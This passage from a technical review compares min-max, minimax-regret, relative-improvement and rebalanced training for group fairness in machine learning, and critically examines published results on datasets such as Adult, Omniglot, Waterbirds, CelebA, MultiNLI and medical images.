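The formula requires that every group can improve on the baseline, and the result depends on which baseline the developer chooses. For binary labels, Han and colleagues suggest predicting the overall share of 1s, which is 3/4 in the running example. Any move away from q = 3/4 harms one of the groups, so the rule returns the baseline. With a baseline of 1/2, group 2 has nothing to gain, and its score would require dividing by zero. With a baseline of 0.4, which is worse than 1/2 for both groups, the rule gives q = 0.58, and each group gets 40% of its possible gain. Han and colleagues accept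 this dependence and advise against baselines that are already a compromise between the groups, but their suggested baseline of 3/4 is such a compromise in this example.

The experiments used 2018 US census survey data to predict the logarithm of full-time workers' income. They compared men with women and white with non-white workers in each of the 50 states, using one of four features at a time, for a total of 400 cases. In 26% of the cases, one group's possible gain was more than twice the other's. In the most striking case, which used age to predict income in North Dakota, non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain as white workers. Minimax regret gave white workers −74% of their possible gain and non-white workers 82%, while the relative rule gave both groups 57%.

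The choice between the two rules is harder than these percentages suggest. If white workers could gain 1 unit of accuracy and non-white workers 10, minimax regret gives them −0.74 and 8.2 units, respectively, and the relative rule gives them 0.57 and 5.7. Switching to the relative rule improves accuracy for white workers by 1.3 units and reduces it for non-white workers by 2.5. Using a single feature also exaggerates the imbalance in possible gains, since the ratio between the two groups' possible gains in North Dakota fell from about ten to about three when all four features were used.

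### The case for raw loss

Regret subtracts a group's lowest achievable loss, but the people in the group still bear that loss. When a wrong prediction leads a bank to refuse a creditworthy applicant, the applicant goes without the loan whether or not a better model was possible. Fallah and colleagues describe group errors as losses per person, which makes raw loss the natural thing to compare. At q = 0.80 in the running example, group 2's regret is no higher than group 1's, but its loss is four times as high.

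The lowest achievable loss is also hard to estimate for small groups. Suppose a developer uses squared loss to fit a linear model with 25 features to a group of 50 people. If the linear model is correct and the noise variance is v, the expected loss on those 50 people is only 0.5v, because the model partly fits the noise. On new people, with normally distributed inputs, it is about 2.04v. Using 0.5v as the lowest achievable loss exaggerates the group's regret. Using 2.04v understates it, which could give the group too little weight when it already has too little data. A network that can fit every training label makes the problem worse. Its lowest training loss is zero for every group, so regret on the training data equals the loss, and minimax regret becomes the same as min-max training.

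With enough data, however, regret can be easier to estimate than loss, because much of the noise cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. For squared loss and a convex set of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n for minimax regret, where n is the number of examples. For min-max training it can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. For relative improvement, the error bound that Han and colleagues prove is divided by the smallest possible gain of any group, so it is least informative when some group has little to gain, which is the situation that motivated the rule.

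The strongest reason to keep track of raw loss is that a group's minimum loss may be high because of earlier neglect. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores predict default less reliably for historically underserved groups. Regret excludes that extra noise as if it were unavoidable, although a lender might reduce it by collecting better information. The same applies to a group with fewer recorded tests. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* interprets zero excess loss to mean that nothing more is achievable within the model class, but a hospital could still record the missing test. Min-max training cannot supply that test, but the group's raw loss stays high until someone records it, even if its regret is already zero.

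## Experiments reported by the authors of the methods

The theory does not determine how much the worst group gains, and it does not guarantee that the spread shrinks when there are three or more groups. The earliest evidence on these questions comes from the papers that introduced the methods, published between 2019 and 2022. The models were small, and the researchers who proposed each method also chose what to compare it with.

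That choice matters because min-max training changes two things at once. It stops large groups from counting for more than small ones, and it gives extra weight to the groups with the highest losses. A developer can make the first change alone by giving every group equal weight, which is called rebalancing. In the running example, where nine tenths of the data come from group 1, rebalancing lowers group 2's loss from 1.52 to 0.837, and min-max training lowers it to 0.693. Rebalancing alone achieves more than four fifths of the improvement.

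### Comparisons with pooled training

Mohri and colleagues compared min-max training with average-loss training on the pooled data and with training on one group alone. In their first test, a logistic regression model used census records from the Adult data set to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The groups were 413 people with a doctorate and 32,148 without one. Another test, motivated by phone keyboards, used a neural language model. Its groups were about 300,000 short sentences of film dialogue and about 50,000 longer sentences from written documents. They measured the language model's performance by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better.

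| Test | Training | Worst group | Other group | All data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy (%) | Pooled | 69.61 (doctorate) | 82.24 | 82.10 | 12.63 |
| Adult, accuracy (%) | Min-max | 71.53 (doctorate) | 80.20 | 80.10 | 8.67 |
| Language, perplexity | Pooled | 96.98 (documents) | 62.50 | 68.18 | 34.48 |
| Language, perplexity | Min-max | 86.33 (documents) | 78.48 | 79.98 | 7.85 |

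On the Adult data, the min-max model's accuracy was 1.92 percentage points higher for the doctorate group and 2.04 points lower for the other group. The doctorate group is much smaller, so in a population with the same composition as the training data, the model would classify about 8 more doctorate holders correctly and about 656 fewer other people.

The narrower gap on Adult is weak evidence for the variance claim, because logistic regression has a convex loss and, with two groups, the theory already rules out a wider gap in the training loss. The theory gives no such guarantee for the language model, whose gap shrank by more than three quarters. Measured in cross-entropy, about two thirds of that narrowing came from worse predictions of dialogue.

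The models trained on one group alone give a rough estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss, and therefore of its regret under other models. On Adult, their accuracy was 73.58% for doctorate holders and 82.29% for everyone else. The pooled model's accuracy was lower by 3.97 points for doctorate holders and 0.05 points for everyone else, and the min-max model's was lower by 2.05 and 2.09 points. Min-max training thus almost equalised the shortfalls but left an accuracy gap of 8.67 points between the two groups.

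The language model gives the opposite result. Models trained on only one kind of text reached perplexities of 83.97 on documents and 61.01 on dialogue. Measured in cross-entropy, pooled training had a regret of 0.144 on documents and 0.024 on dialogue. Min-max training changed these to 0.028 and 0.252, so the gap nearly doubled and dialogue became the group with the higher regret. The min-max model looks much fairer than the pooled model when they are compared by loss, but less fair when they are compared by regret.

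Mohri and colleagues did not test equal weighting of the groups, although it could have mattered in both cases. Doctorate holders make up 1.3% of the Adult training data, so equal weights would have raised their influence about fortyfold. Documents make up only a seventh of the sentences, though closer to 30% of the words. The worst group did improve, but these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement required a worst-case objective.

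### Groups that already counted equally

In their remaining experiment, Mohri and colleagues treated each of three classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, as a group. The groups were the same size, so rebalancing cannot explain the results. The model was again a logistic regression, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

| Training | Shirt | Pullover | T-shirt/top | All | Standard deviation |
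|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 71.2% | 87.8% | 86.2% | 81.8% | 7.5 |
| Min-max | 74.5% | 87.6% | 84.9% | 82.3% | 5.6 |

Here the worst group improved, the spread fell (the standard deviations are calculated from the three accuracies) and the average rose slightly. The higher average is consistent with the theory, which says that min-max training cannot achieve a lower mean training loss than the model that minimizes that loss. These figures are accuracies on new images, and accuracy can rise without cross-entropy falling.

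Chance may explain some of the gain, however. Accuracy on shirts varies a lot between runs, and Mohri and colleagues report it as 71.2 ± 7.8 and 74.5 ± 6.0 without saying what the ± figures measure. If they are standard deviations over the 50 runs, the difference of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 1.4 and is probably real. If they are standard errors, the difference could easily be noise. The groups are also unusual because each contains only one label. Extra weight on shirts tends to make the model predict "shirt" more often, which raises accuracy on shirts. Extra weight on a demographic group containing several labels would not raise its accuracy in this way.

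The sine-curve experiment by Collins and colleagues provides better evidence. Their method is a min-max version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Ordinary MAML looks for starting parameters from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few gradient steps, and it does this by minimising the average loss after those steps.

Each problem is to reconstruct a sine curve from 5 or 10 points. A task consists of all curves whose amplitude lies in an interval of width 0.01, which gives 490 tasks with amplitudes from 0.1 to 5. Training used 100 of them, 95 easy ones with amplitudes up to 1.05 and 5 hard ones with amplitudes of 4.95 or more. High-amplitude tasks are harder partly because errors scale with amplitude. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.005 at an amplitude of 0.1 and 12.5 at an amplitude of 5. Both methods drew the 100 training tasks with equal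 probability, so the baseline was already rebalanced. The table gives the mean squared errors on all 490 tasks, averaged over five trials.

| Points | Training | Mean error | Worst task | Standard deviation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | MAML | 1.02 | 3.89 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Min-max | 1.09 | 2.82 | 0.43 |
| 10 | MAML | 0.66 | 2.57 | 0.54 |
| 10 | Min-max | 0.77 | 1.68 | 0.25 |

Min-max training cut the standard deviation by about half compared with MAML, but raised the mean error by 7% with 5 points and 17% with 10. This is the clearest support for the variance claim in any of these papers. It is stronger than the evidence for a lower worst error, even though training targets the worst error. With 5 points, the 95% intervals for the standard deviation are 0.74 to 1.02 for MAML and 0.40 to 0.46 for min-max training, whereas the intervals for the worst error overlap slightly. The result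 also holds beyond the tasks in the training objective, since 390 of the 490 tasks were not used in training.

This result may not carry over to other kinds of groups. The tasks differ mainly in amplitude, so the spread may have fallen because of the family of models, as in the running example. The worst-task figures are also rough, because Collins and colleagues tested about ten curves per task, and the highest of 490 noisy averages tends to overstate the true worst error.

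A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Collins and colleagues suggested why the mean was higher. Once an easy task has a lower loss than a hard one, improving the easy task further does not improve the min-max objective, even if the model could do better on it. This explanation matches the theory, but it remains a conjecture without errors broken down by amplitude.

Gu and colleagues also used a baseline that weights tasks equally. Their algorithm, MORBiT, trains a component that all tasks share and a separate linear model for each task. In one test, the shared component was a network that turns images into features for ten two-class tasks from Fashion-MNIST. In another, it was a set of hyperparameters (settings that control training) for 16 tasks from a letter-recognition data set. A third test repeated the sine problem with a shared network. Each result combines 10 trials.

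In the image and letter tests, min-max training clearly lowered the worst task's loss on both the validation data and new data. The result on new data is more informative, because the algorithm minimises the validation loss directly. In the sine test, the benefit was larger on unseen tasks than on those used in training. Gu and colleagues plot only the worst task's loss, not the average loss or the spread, so the experiments don't test their claim about variance regularisation. Each task also has its own linear model, which makes conflicts between tasks milder than they would be if one model had to serve everyone.

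### The rebalancing confound in Omniglot

Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Collins and colleagues treated each alphabet as a task, training on 25 alphabets and testing on 20 others. In an N-way, K-shot problem, the model sees K examples of each of N characters from one alphabet and must recognise new examples of them. The table gives accuracy on the unseen alphabets, first for MAML and then for the min-max method. It combines the published results with more from the preprint by Collins and colleagues, in which the mean weights every alphabet equally.

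| Problem | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst alphabet (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way, 1-shot | 93.5 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 85.3 | 3.84 → 3.50 |
| 10-way, 5-shot | 92.1 → 93.8 | 82.9 → 87.7 | 3.8 → 3.2 |
| 20-way, 1-shot | 67.6 → 74.3 | 49.7 → 58.4 | 9.10 → 8.70 |
| 20-way, 5-shot | 80.0 → 87.6 | 67.9 → 78.2 | 6.84 → 5.39 |

The 20-way, 1-shot result shows that the worst case is a poor guide to the spread. Accuracy on the worst alphabet rose 8.7 points, but mean accuracy rose 6.7 and the standard deviation barely changed, so most of the worst alphabet's gain came from a model that was better overall. For 10-way, 1-shot problems, the mean fell from 85.9% to 83.6% and the standard deviation rose from 6.3 to 6.6, though a change that small could be due to chance. The spread clearly shrank only for 20-way, 5-shot problems. Some of that reduction may be due to the higher mean, since accuracies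 near 100% can't differ as much.

The min-max method was designed for the worst case, so it is odd that it also beat average-loss training on the average. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether MAML had overfitted its training tasks. Collins and colleagues give much the same explanation, that training with MAML concentrated on the most frequent alphabets. This happened because they sampled each alphabet for MAML in proportion to the number of different sets of N characters it contains, but sampled all alphabets equally often for the min-max method.

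These rules differ greatly when N is large. An alphabet with 50 characters contains about 40 times as many sets of 5 as an alphabet with 25 characters, but about 890 million times as many sets of 20. The training run used 480,000 problems (60,000 steps with 8 problems each), so in 20-way training MAML would almost never have trained on an alphabet of 25 characters if the data also included one of 50.

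The accuracies on the training alphabets fit this account. In the 20-way, 1-shot case, MAML averaged 99.2% with alphabets weighted by their number of problems, but scored 33.9% on its worst alphabet. Min-max training averaged 92.2% with the same weighting and scored 82.4% on its worst alphabet. With all alphabets weighted equally, the average was 76.5% for MAML and 90.0% for min-max training. Rebalanced average-loss training would aim at this equal-weight average directly. If both methods reached their optimum, its mean loss on these alphabets would be no higher than that of min-max training, so the rise in the equal-weight average is not evidence for the worst-case objective.

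The training settings also suggest that rebalancing accounted for much of the effect. In the 20-way experiments, each step raised an alphabet's weight by an average of 0.00001 times its loss, before the algorithm adjusted the weights to sum to one. If an alphabet's loss stayed 0.1 above the average for the entire run, its weight would rise from 0.04 to 0.10. This 2.5-fold increase is far smaller than the effect of the sampling rule. The sine experiment used a weight step at least ten times as large, so its weights could become much more unequal.

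Collins and colleagues also ran a test on mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. This test probably has the same problem. They divided 64 classes at random into eight training tasks of 6 to 10 classes each and used 5-way, 1-shot problems. A task with 10 classes has 252 possible sets of five, while a task with 6 classes has only 6. If MAML again sampled in proportion to these numbers, the smallest task supplied less than 1% of its training problems. MAML's accuracy on its worst training task was 48.0%, close to its 46.6% average on entirely new tasks, as one would expect if it had hardly trained on that task.

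Min-max training raised the worst training task's accuracy to 60.7%, while the weighted average fell from 70.1% to 63.2%. On four new tasks, the average rose from 46.6% to 48.5% and the worst from 44.7% to 45.9%. The gap between them grew slightly, from 1.9 to 2.6 points, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude much from this.

One reviewer asked for a comparison with the plain average of the task losses, which might also help with rare tasks, but the published image experiments do not include one. They show that MAML with skewed sampling neglects small tasks and that the min-max method corrects this. They do not show whether simple rebalancing would have done as well.

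### Comparisons with equal-error models

Diana and colleagues were more interested in whether min-max training beats methods that force all groups to have the same error. They proved that, for exact solutions, the min-max model is at least as good for every group. Their experiments show how large the difference can be and what happens when the solutions are not exact. Most of the errors they report are on the training data.

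The regression tests used exact solutions. One test used hourly bike rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Switching from the min-max model to one with equal errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to the maximum across seasons and lowered none. The min-max model was therefore better for two seasons, although its errors varied more between seasons.

Min-max training produced more equal losses on a data set on violent crime in 1,594 US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Under average-loss training, squared error was highest in communities where Black residents were the largest group and lowest, at 0.005, in those where white residents were the largest group. Min-max training reduced the highest error to just under 0.02 and nearly equalised the errors of three of the four groups. The error for white-plurality communities rose to a little below the same level,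 so the errors converged partly because predictions for these communities became less accurate.

Diana and colleagues correctly observe that ties among the worst-off groups are common, but that the remaining groups can have much lower errors. They also conclude that a min-max solution always equalises at least two groups when losses vary continuously, which is slightly too strong, as the earlier example with a very noisy group shows.

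### When the learner is only a heuristic

For classification, where exact solutions are impractical, Diana and colleagues used two heuristic learners, logistic regression and the paired regression classifier. The paired classifier fits two linear regressions to predict the loss from assigning each label, then picks the label with the lower predicted loss. The equal-error method sometimes gives examples negative weights, so it had to use the paired classifier, while min-max training could use either.

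The largest difference came from data on 45,211 people whom a Portuguese bank contacted in marketing campaigns, divided into 12 groups by occupation. The models predict who will subscribe to a term deposit.

| Method | Learner | Highest group error | Errors across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Logistic regression | 0.22 | From 0.07 to 0.22 |
| Min-max | Paired classifier | About 0.29 | Nearly equal |
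| Equal error | Paired classifier | About 0.29 | Nearly equal |

With the same learner, the two methods give nearly the same result. Min-max training has a lower error for every group when the first and last rows are compared, but that improvement comes from logistic regression, and Diana and colleagues also attribute it to the learner. Min-max training still deserves some credit, because its non-negative weights let it use the better learner. The model with the lowest error for every group also has by far the largest gap, so it would rank last if fairness were judged by the spread.

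On COMPAS, with defendants grouped by race and sex, the min-max model did better than the equal-error model for every group, though by a smaller margin. This held with both learners, so the choice of learner cannot fully explain the result.

A different problem appeared in data on 395 Portuguese students, grouped by sex. Diana and colleagues measured how the overall error changed as they tightened the limit on the worst group's error. For the logistic loss, which the algorithm minimises, lowering the worst group's loss raised the average, as expected. Classification errors changed erratically, and the overall and worst-group errors often fell together. This could not happen if the starting model had the lowest possible overall error. In such a case, a lower worst-group error may show only that the original model was a poor solution and that reweighting happened to lead to a better one.

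Results on new data were mostly reassuring. On the bike data, with a little over 2,000 hours per season, the group errors were almost the same on held-out records as in training. On internet traffic data, with a quarter of the records held out, the highest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on the held-out records. Diana and colleagues call this strong generalisation because the difference is only 0.0007, but it is an increase of about a third. The highest error also moved from the network protocol that training had protected most to a different one.

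## Flexible models and independent comparisons

Most of the models in those experiments were small, so helping one group tended to hurt another. A more flexible model may be able to fit every group at once, and average-loss training may then do as well on the worst group as min-max training. *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens under two conditions.

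### A separate answer for every group

The features must identify each person's group exactly, as they do when the group is itself a feature. If the class of allowed models contains f and g, it must also contain the model that uses f for one group and g for everyone else.

If average-loss training returned a model that did worse on some group than another allowed model, we could use the other model for that group and keep the trained model for everyone else. The combined model would also be allowed and would have a lower average loss, which contradicts the trained model having the lowest. Average-loss training therefore gives every group the lowest loss that any allowed model can achieve on it, so no allowed model can have a lower worst-group loss. In effect, the problem splits into one problem per group, and a group's weight doesn't matter as long as it is positive, because it doesn't change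 which model is best for that group.

In the running example, a model that receives the group as an input would predict 1 for group 1 and 1/2 for group 2, with losses of 0 and 0.693. A shared q of 3/4 gives both groups higher losses, 0.288 and 0.837, but a smaller gap, 0.549 instead of 0.693. With the group as an input, min-max training also reaches a worst-group loss of 0.693, but it minimizes only the largest loss, so it may leave group 1 with any loss up to 0.693. Whenever the theorem applies, min-max training can produce a smaller spread than average-loss training only by giving some group a higher loss than necessary.

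Linear models generally fail the second condition. A linear model with the group as a feature can add a constant for each group, but it has to use the same slope for everyone. If income rises with age in one group and falls in another, no single slope fits both. Decision trees can split on the group first and then treat each branch separately, so trees of unlimited depth meet the condition. Trees with a depth limit fail it, though they may come close, since combining two trees of depth 8 can require a tree of depth 9.

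The theorem is about loss on the training data, so it leaves out one reason for groups to share a model. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana and colleagues point out that separate models remove the trade-offs between groups, but that a shared model can make up for a small group's lack of data with data from larger, related groups. A group of 50 people may reach its lowest training loss with its own model and still get poor predictions for new members. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues add that separate models require groups that don't overlap and must use the protected attribute as an input.

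Singh and colleagues prove that even when the group is not among the features, average-loss training is still optimal for every group if the features contain everything about the group that helps to predict the label and the trained model makes the best possible prediction for each input. The running example in its original form violates the first condition, because members of the two groups look identical to the model but have different shares of 1s. Groups defined partly by the label violate it too. Singh and colleagues note that Martinez and colleagues had found only minor differences between min-max and average-loss training except on data with groups defined partly by the label.

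### Tests on 36 data sets

To see whether the result holds in practice, Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on 36 data sets of 299 to 378,817 records each. The models predicted things like income, employment, loan default and hospital outcomes, for groups defined mostly by sex, race, age or occupation. Singh and colleagues included group membership as a feature in every model and used MinimaxFair for the min-max training.

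Their tests treat two worst-group results as equivalent if they differ by less than 0.01, which is one percentage point for accuracy. The table gives p-values for comparing average-loss training with min-max training. A p-value below 0.05 supports the claim in its column heading. "Not worse" includes results that are worse by less than 0.01.

| Model | Not worse, training cross-entropy | Equivalent, training cross-entropy | Not worse, accuracy on new data | Equivalent, accuracy on new data |
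|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.73 | <0.001 | 0.37 |
| Linear support vector classifier | <0.001 | 1.00 | <0.001 | 0.99 |
| Decision tree, depth 8 | 0.011 | 0.99 | <0.001 | 0.47 |
| Random forest | 0.001 | 0.98 | <0.001 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | 0.005 | 0.99 | <0.001 | 0.92 |

Average-loss training passed nine of the ten tests for being no worse and none for equivalence. Where a value is near 0 in a "not worse" column and near 1 in the column beside it, average-loss training did better by more than 0.01. On training data, an exact min-max solution could not do worse in such a comparison if the learner minimised the loss being compared. But MinimaxFair has no convergence guarantee for a non-convex classification loss, and its neural networks sometimes had very low accuracy, which Singh and colleagues attribute to difficulties with optimisation. The results are good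 evidence against running MinimaxFair on data like these, but less direct evidence for the theorem.

A cleaner test compares average-loss training with models fitted to each group separately. On training cross-entropy, random forests passed the equivalence test (p < 0.001) and neural networks narrowly missed it (p = 0.069). Roughly as expected for less flexible models, decision trees of depth 2 failed the test for equivalence with min-max training in accuracy, while trees of depth 4 and 8 passed. A depth-2 tree that splits on the group can split only once more on each branch.

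The p-values treat the 36 data sets as independent, but 24 of them come from one census survey, with three prediction problems in four states and two ways of grouping the same people. Singh and colleagues also compare only the worst group, so the tests don't show what happened to the spread.

### When the training loss reaches zero

A large neural network can also make average-loss and min-max training coincide in an unhelpful way, by memorising the training data. If every group's training loss is close to zero, so is the largest one, and average-loss training has already solved the min-max problem. The group weights then barely change, because the exponential rule multiplies each of them by a number close to 1.

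Sagawa and colleagues studied this on three data sets whose groups combine the label with a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and the background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

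The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first on the training data and then on new data. The strong penalty discourages large parameters, and early stopping ends training before the network has memorised all the training data.

| Data set | Setting | Average-loss training | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 → 60.0 | 100.0 → 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7 → 21.3 | 97.5 → 84.6 |
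| CelebA | Standard | 99.9 → 41.1 | 100.0 → 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4 → 37.8 | 93.4 → 86.7 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9 → 65.7 | 99.0 → 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6 → 66.0 | 83.3 → 77.7 |

With standard settings, min-max training made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 16.9 points. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe it as making almost no difference on all three data sets. One possible reason for the gain on Waterbirds is that the group weights still differ early in training, before the losses vanish, and so influence which of the many zero-loss models the network reaches.

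An artificial example shows how a network can classify every training example correctly and still fail on new members of a small group. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, built a data set with one reliable feature, which alone would classify almost every case correctly, and one spurious feature that agrees with the label about nine times in ten. They made the spurious feature four times as large, so a model learns it faster, and added 1,200 features of pure noise. A model trained to minimise average loss relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. New examples have different noise, so the model gets new exceptions wrong.

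Once regularisation prevents the network from memorising the training data, it can no longer fit every example, and the two kinds of training lose accuracy on different groups. Average-loss training does badly on the smallest groups, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on Waterbirds even on the training data. The strong-penalty rows therefore exaggerate the benefit of min-max training, because the penalty that helps it makes average-loss training worse. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, min-max training still produced a large improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 63.7% to 91.4%. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. This average weights groups by their share of the data, so accuracy must have fallen somewhat in larger groups.

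### What the smallest group allows

Regularisation narrows the gap between training and test results but does not remove it, and the gap is usually widest for small groups. With the strong penalty, the Waterbirds model's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

The bound that Mohri and colleagues prove for new data expresses the effect of group size through a quantity called skewness. If group i supplies nᵢ of the n training examples and has weight wᵢ, the skewness is

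n × (w₁²/n₁ + … + wₖ²/nₖ).

The margin of error for the weighted loss includes a term proportional to √(skewness/n). Suppose three groups have 9,000, 900 and 100 examples.

| Weighting | Skewness | Margin, relative to average-loss training |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the data | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| All weight on the smallest group | 100 | 10 |

The guarantee for min-max training has to hold for every weighting of the groups, including the one that puts all the weight on the smallest group. It therefore depends on that group's size, and ten times as much data from the largest group would not improve it. In Waterbirds the highest skewness is 4,795/56, or about 86, which makes the margin about nine times as wide as for the average loss. These are upper limits on the error, and a network that already has good features from other training may do much better.

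Sagawa and colleagues use the same idea to correct the training losses. Before taking the maximum, they add C/√nᵢ to each group's loss, where nᵢ is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest. The added term accounts for how much a group's loss will probably rise on new data, whereas minimax regret subtracts a constant from each group's loss.

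The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. At C = 4, the correction was too strong on Waterbirds, improving results for small groups but worsening them for large ones. The correction can't be used with average-loss training, since adding a constant to an average doesn't change which model minimises it.

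### Equal weights as a rival

The experiments with spurious features don't show how much of the gain a developer could get by simply balancing the groups, a question that also came up with Omniglot. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by drawing from every group with equal probability, and Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider search over training settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data, in per cent. Only Idrissi and colleagues used CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model must label as toxic or not. Its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a race.

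| Data set | Study | Average-loss training | Balanced sampling | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| CelebA | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiNLI | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
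| CivilComments | Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3 | 72.0 | 69.9 |

Even in Sagawa and colleagues' figures, balancing achieves more than 85% of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA. With MultiNLI excluded, balanced sampling and min-max training both average 81.3% in Idrissi and colleagues' figures.

More surprisingly, average-loss training (first column) reached 85.5% on Waterbirds for Idrissi and colleagues, and the advantage of min-max training shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. This wider search is probably the main reason the advantage shrank, so much of the apparent effect of the objective may have come from tuning.

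Group labels matter a great deal for that tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, min-max training's worst-group accuracy over the four data sets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. Average-loss training with group-based tuning reached 73.5%. A developer who has group labels only for a small held-out set may do better using them to tune average-loss training than tuning min-max training without them.

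Idrissi and colleagues also tried a cruder method, discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 images, fewer than 5% of the total, but it gave the highest worst-group accuracy of the seven methods they tested, 89.1%. So few images were presumably enough because the network had already learned from a large collection of other photographs. Across the four data sets, the method's worst-group accuracy averaged 1.7 points lower than that of min-max training, and it took about a seventh of the time.

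MultiNLI is a real exception, and the advantage is about the same size in both studies. The models there were versions of BERT, an early language model. Balanced sampling draws a sixth of the training examples from the smallest of the six groups, which makes up only 0.7% of the data. Sagawa and colleagues found that this overemphasises the rare group and worsens results for the others. Unlike balanced sampling's fixed weights, min-max training can lower a group's weight as soon as its loss falls. However, adjustable weights do not guarantee good behaviour in language models, since Ramesh and colleagues observed a collapse onto single reasoning tasks.

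Idrissi and colleagues report only the worst group, so their results can't settle whether the spread fell or what the better-off groups paid.

### Spurious features and demographic groups

Waterbirds is an easy case in one respect, because a model that recognises the bird instead of the background can do well on all four groups, with little need to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on another. Average-loss training does not find that model because the background alone gives 95% accuracy. When the groups are balanced, the background does not predict the bird, so the shortcut is useless. With demographic groups, there may be no shortcut to remove. If outcomes are harder to predict for old patients than for young ones, reweighting may only shift errors between the two groups.

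Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separated these situations in a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 data sets, for which they trained more than 10,000 models. The four situations are spurious correlation, class imbalance (some labels are rare), attribute imbalance (some kinds of people or objects are rare), and training data with no examples of some attributes. They then tested balancing on the network layers that extract features from the input and on the final classifier. The table shows the improvement in worst-group accuracy over average-loss training.

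| Main problem in the data | Balancing the final classifier | Balancing the feature layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attributes missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This fits the idea that networks trained on average loss already contain the features needed to recognise a waterbird, but that their final classifier uses the wrong ones. It also suggests that the large gains on the best-known data sets won't carry over to groups that are merely rare.

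Part of the contrast comes from the setup, though. In their main results, Yang and colleagues withheld the attributes from both training and tuning, so methods designed for groups had to treat each class as a group, and balancing classes can do little to correct an imbalance between kinds of people. Min-max training performed much better when the attributes were available in training.

In the version without attributes, min-max training over classes had an average worst-group accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 59.9% for average-loss training. It did better on seven data sets and worse on five. One chest X-ray data set, CheXpert, accounts for 60% of the total improvement, with a rise from 41.7% to 74.7%. Resampling the classes reached 74.3% on CheXpert, so almost all of that gain was possible without a worst-case objective. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray data set, where the main problem is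 attribute imbalance, average-loss training reached 68.6% and the best of 16 alternatives reached 68.7%.

Yang and colleagues also found that, across models, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. In medicine, a model that improves by the min-max criterion could therefore identify more of the sick patients in its worst group but also send more healthy people for treatment, which could make it a worse tool for doctors.

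### Medical images and patient records

In two independent comparisons, the methods had access to the demographic labels that Yang and colleagues withheld. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, from skin photographs to brain scans, with age, sex, race or skin type as the protected attribute. They compared average-loss training with ten alternatives, including min-max training and resampling. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and looked at the lowest AUC of any group and the gap between the highest and lowest.

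No method was significantly better than average-loss training, whether the test images came from the same source or a different one, so there was no reliable gain for the worst group or reduction in the spread. The choice of settings mattered more, as Idrissi and colleagues had also found, and picking the model with the best worst-group result could help even with ordinary training. However, some of the datasets are tiny. One has 110 brain scans and another has 308 lung scans, so a moderate benefit could easily go undetected.

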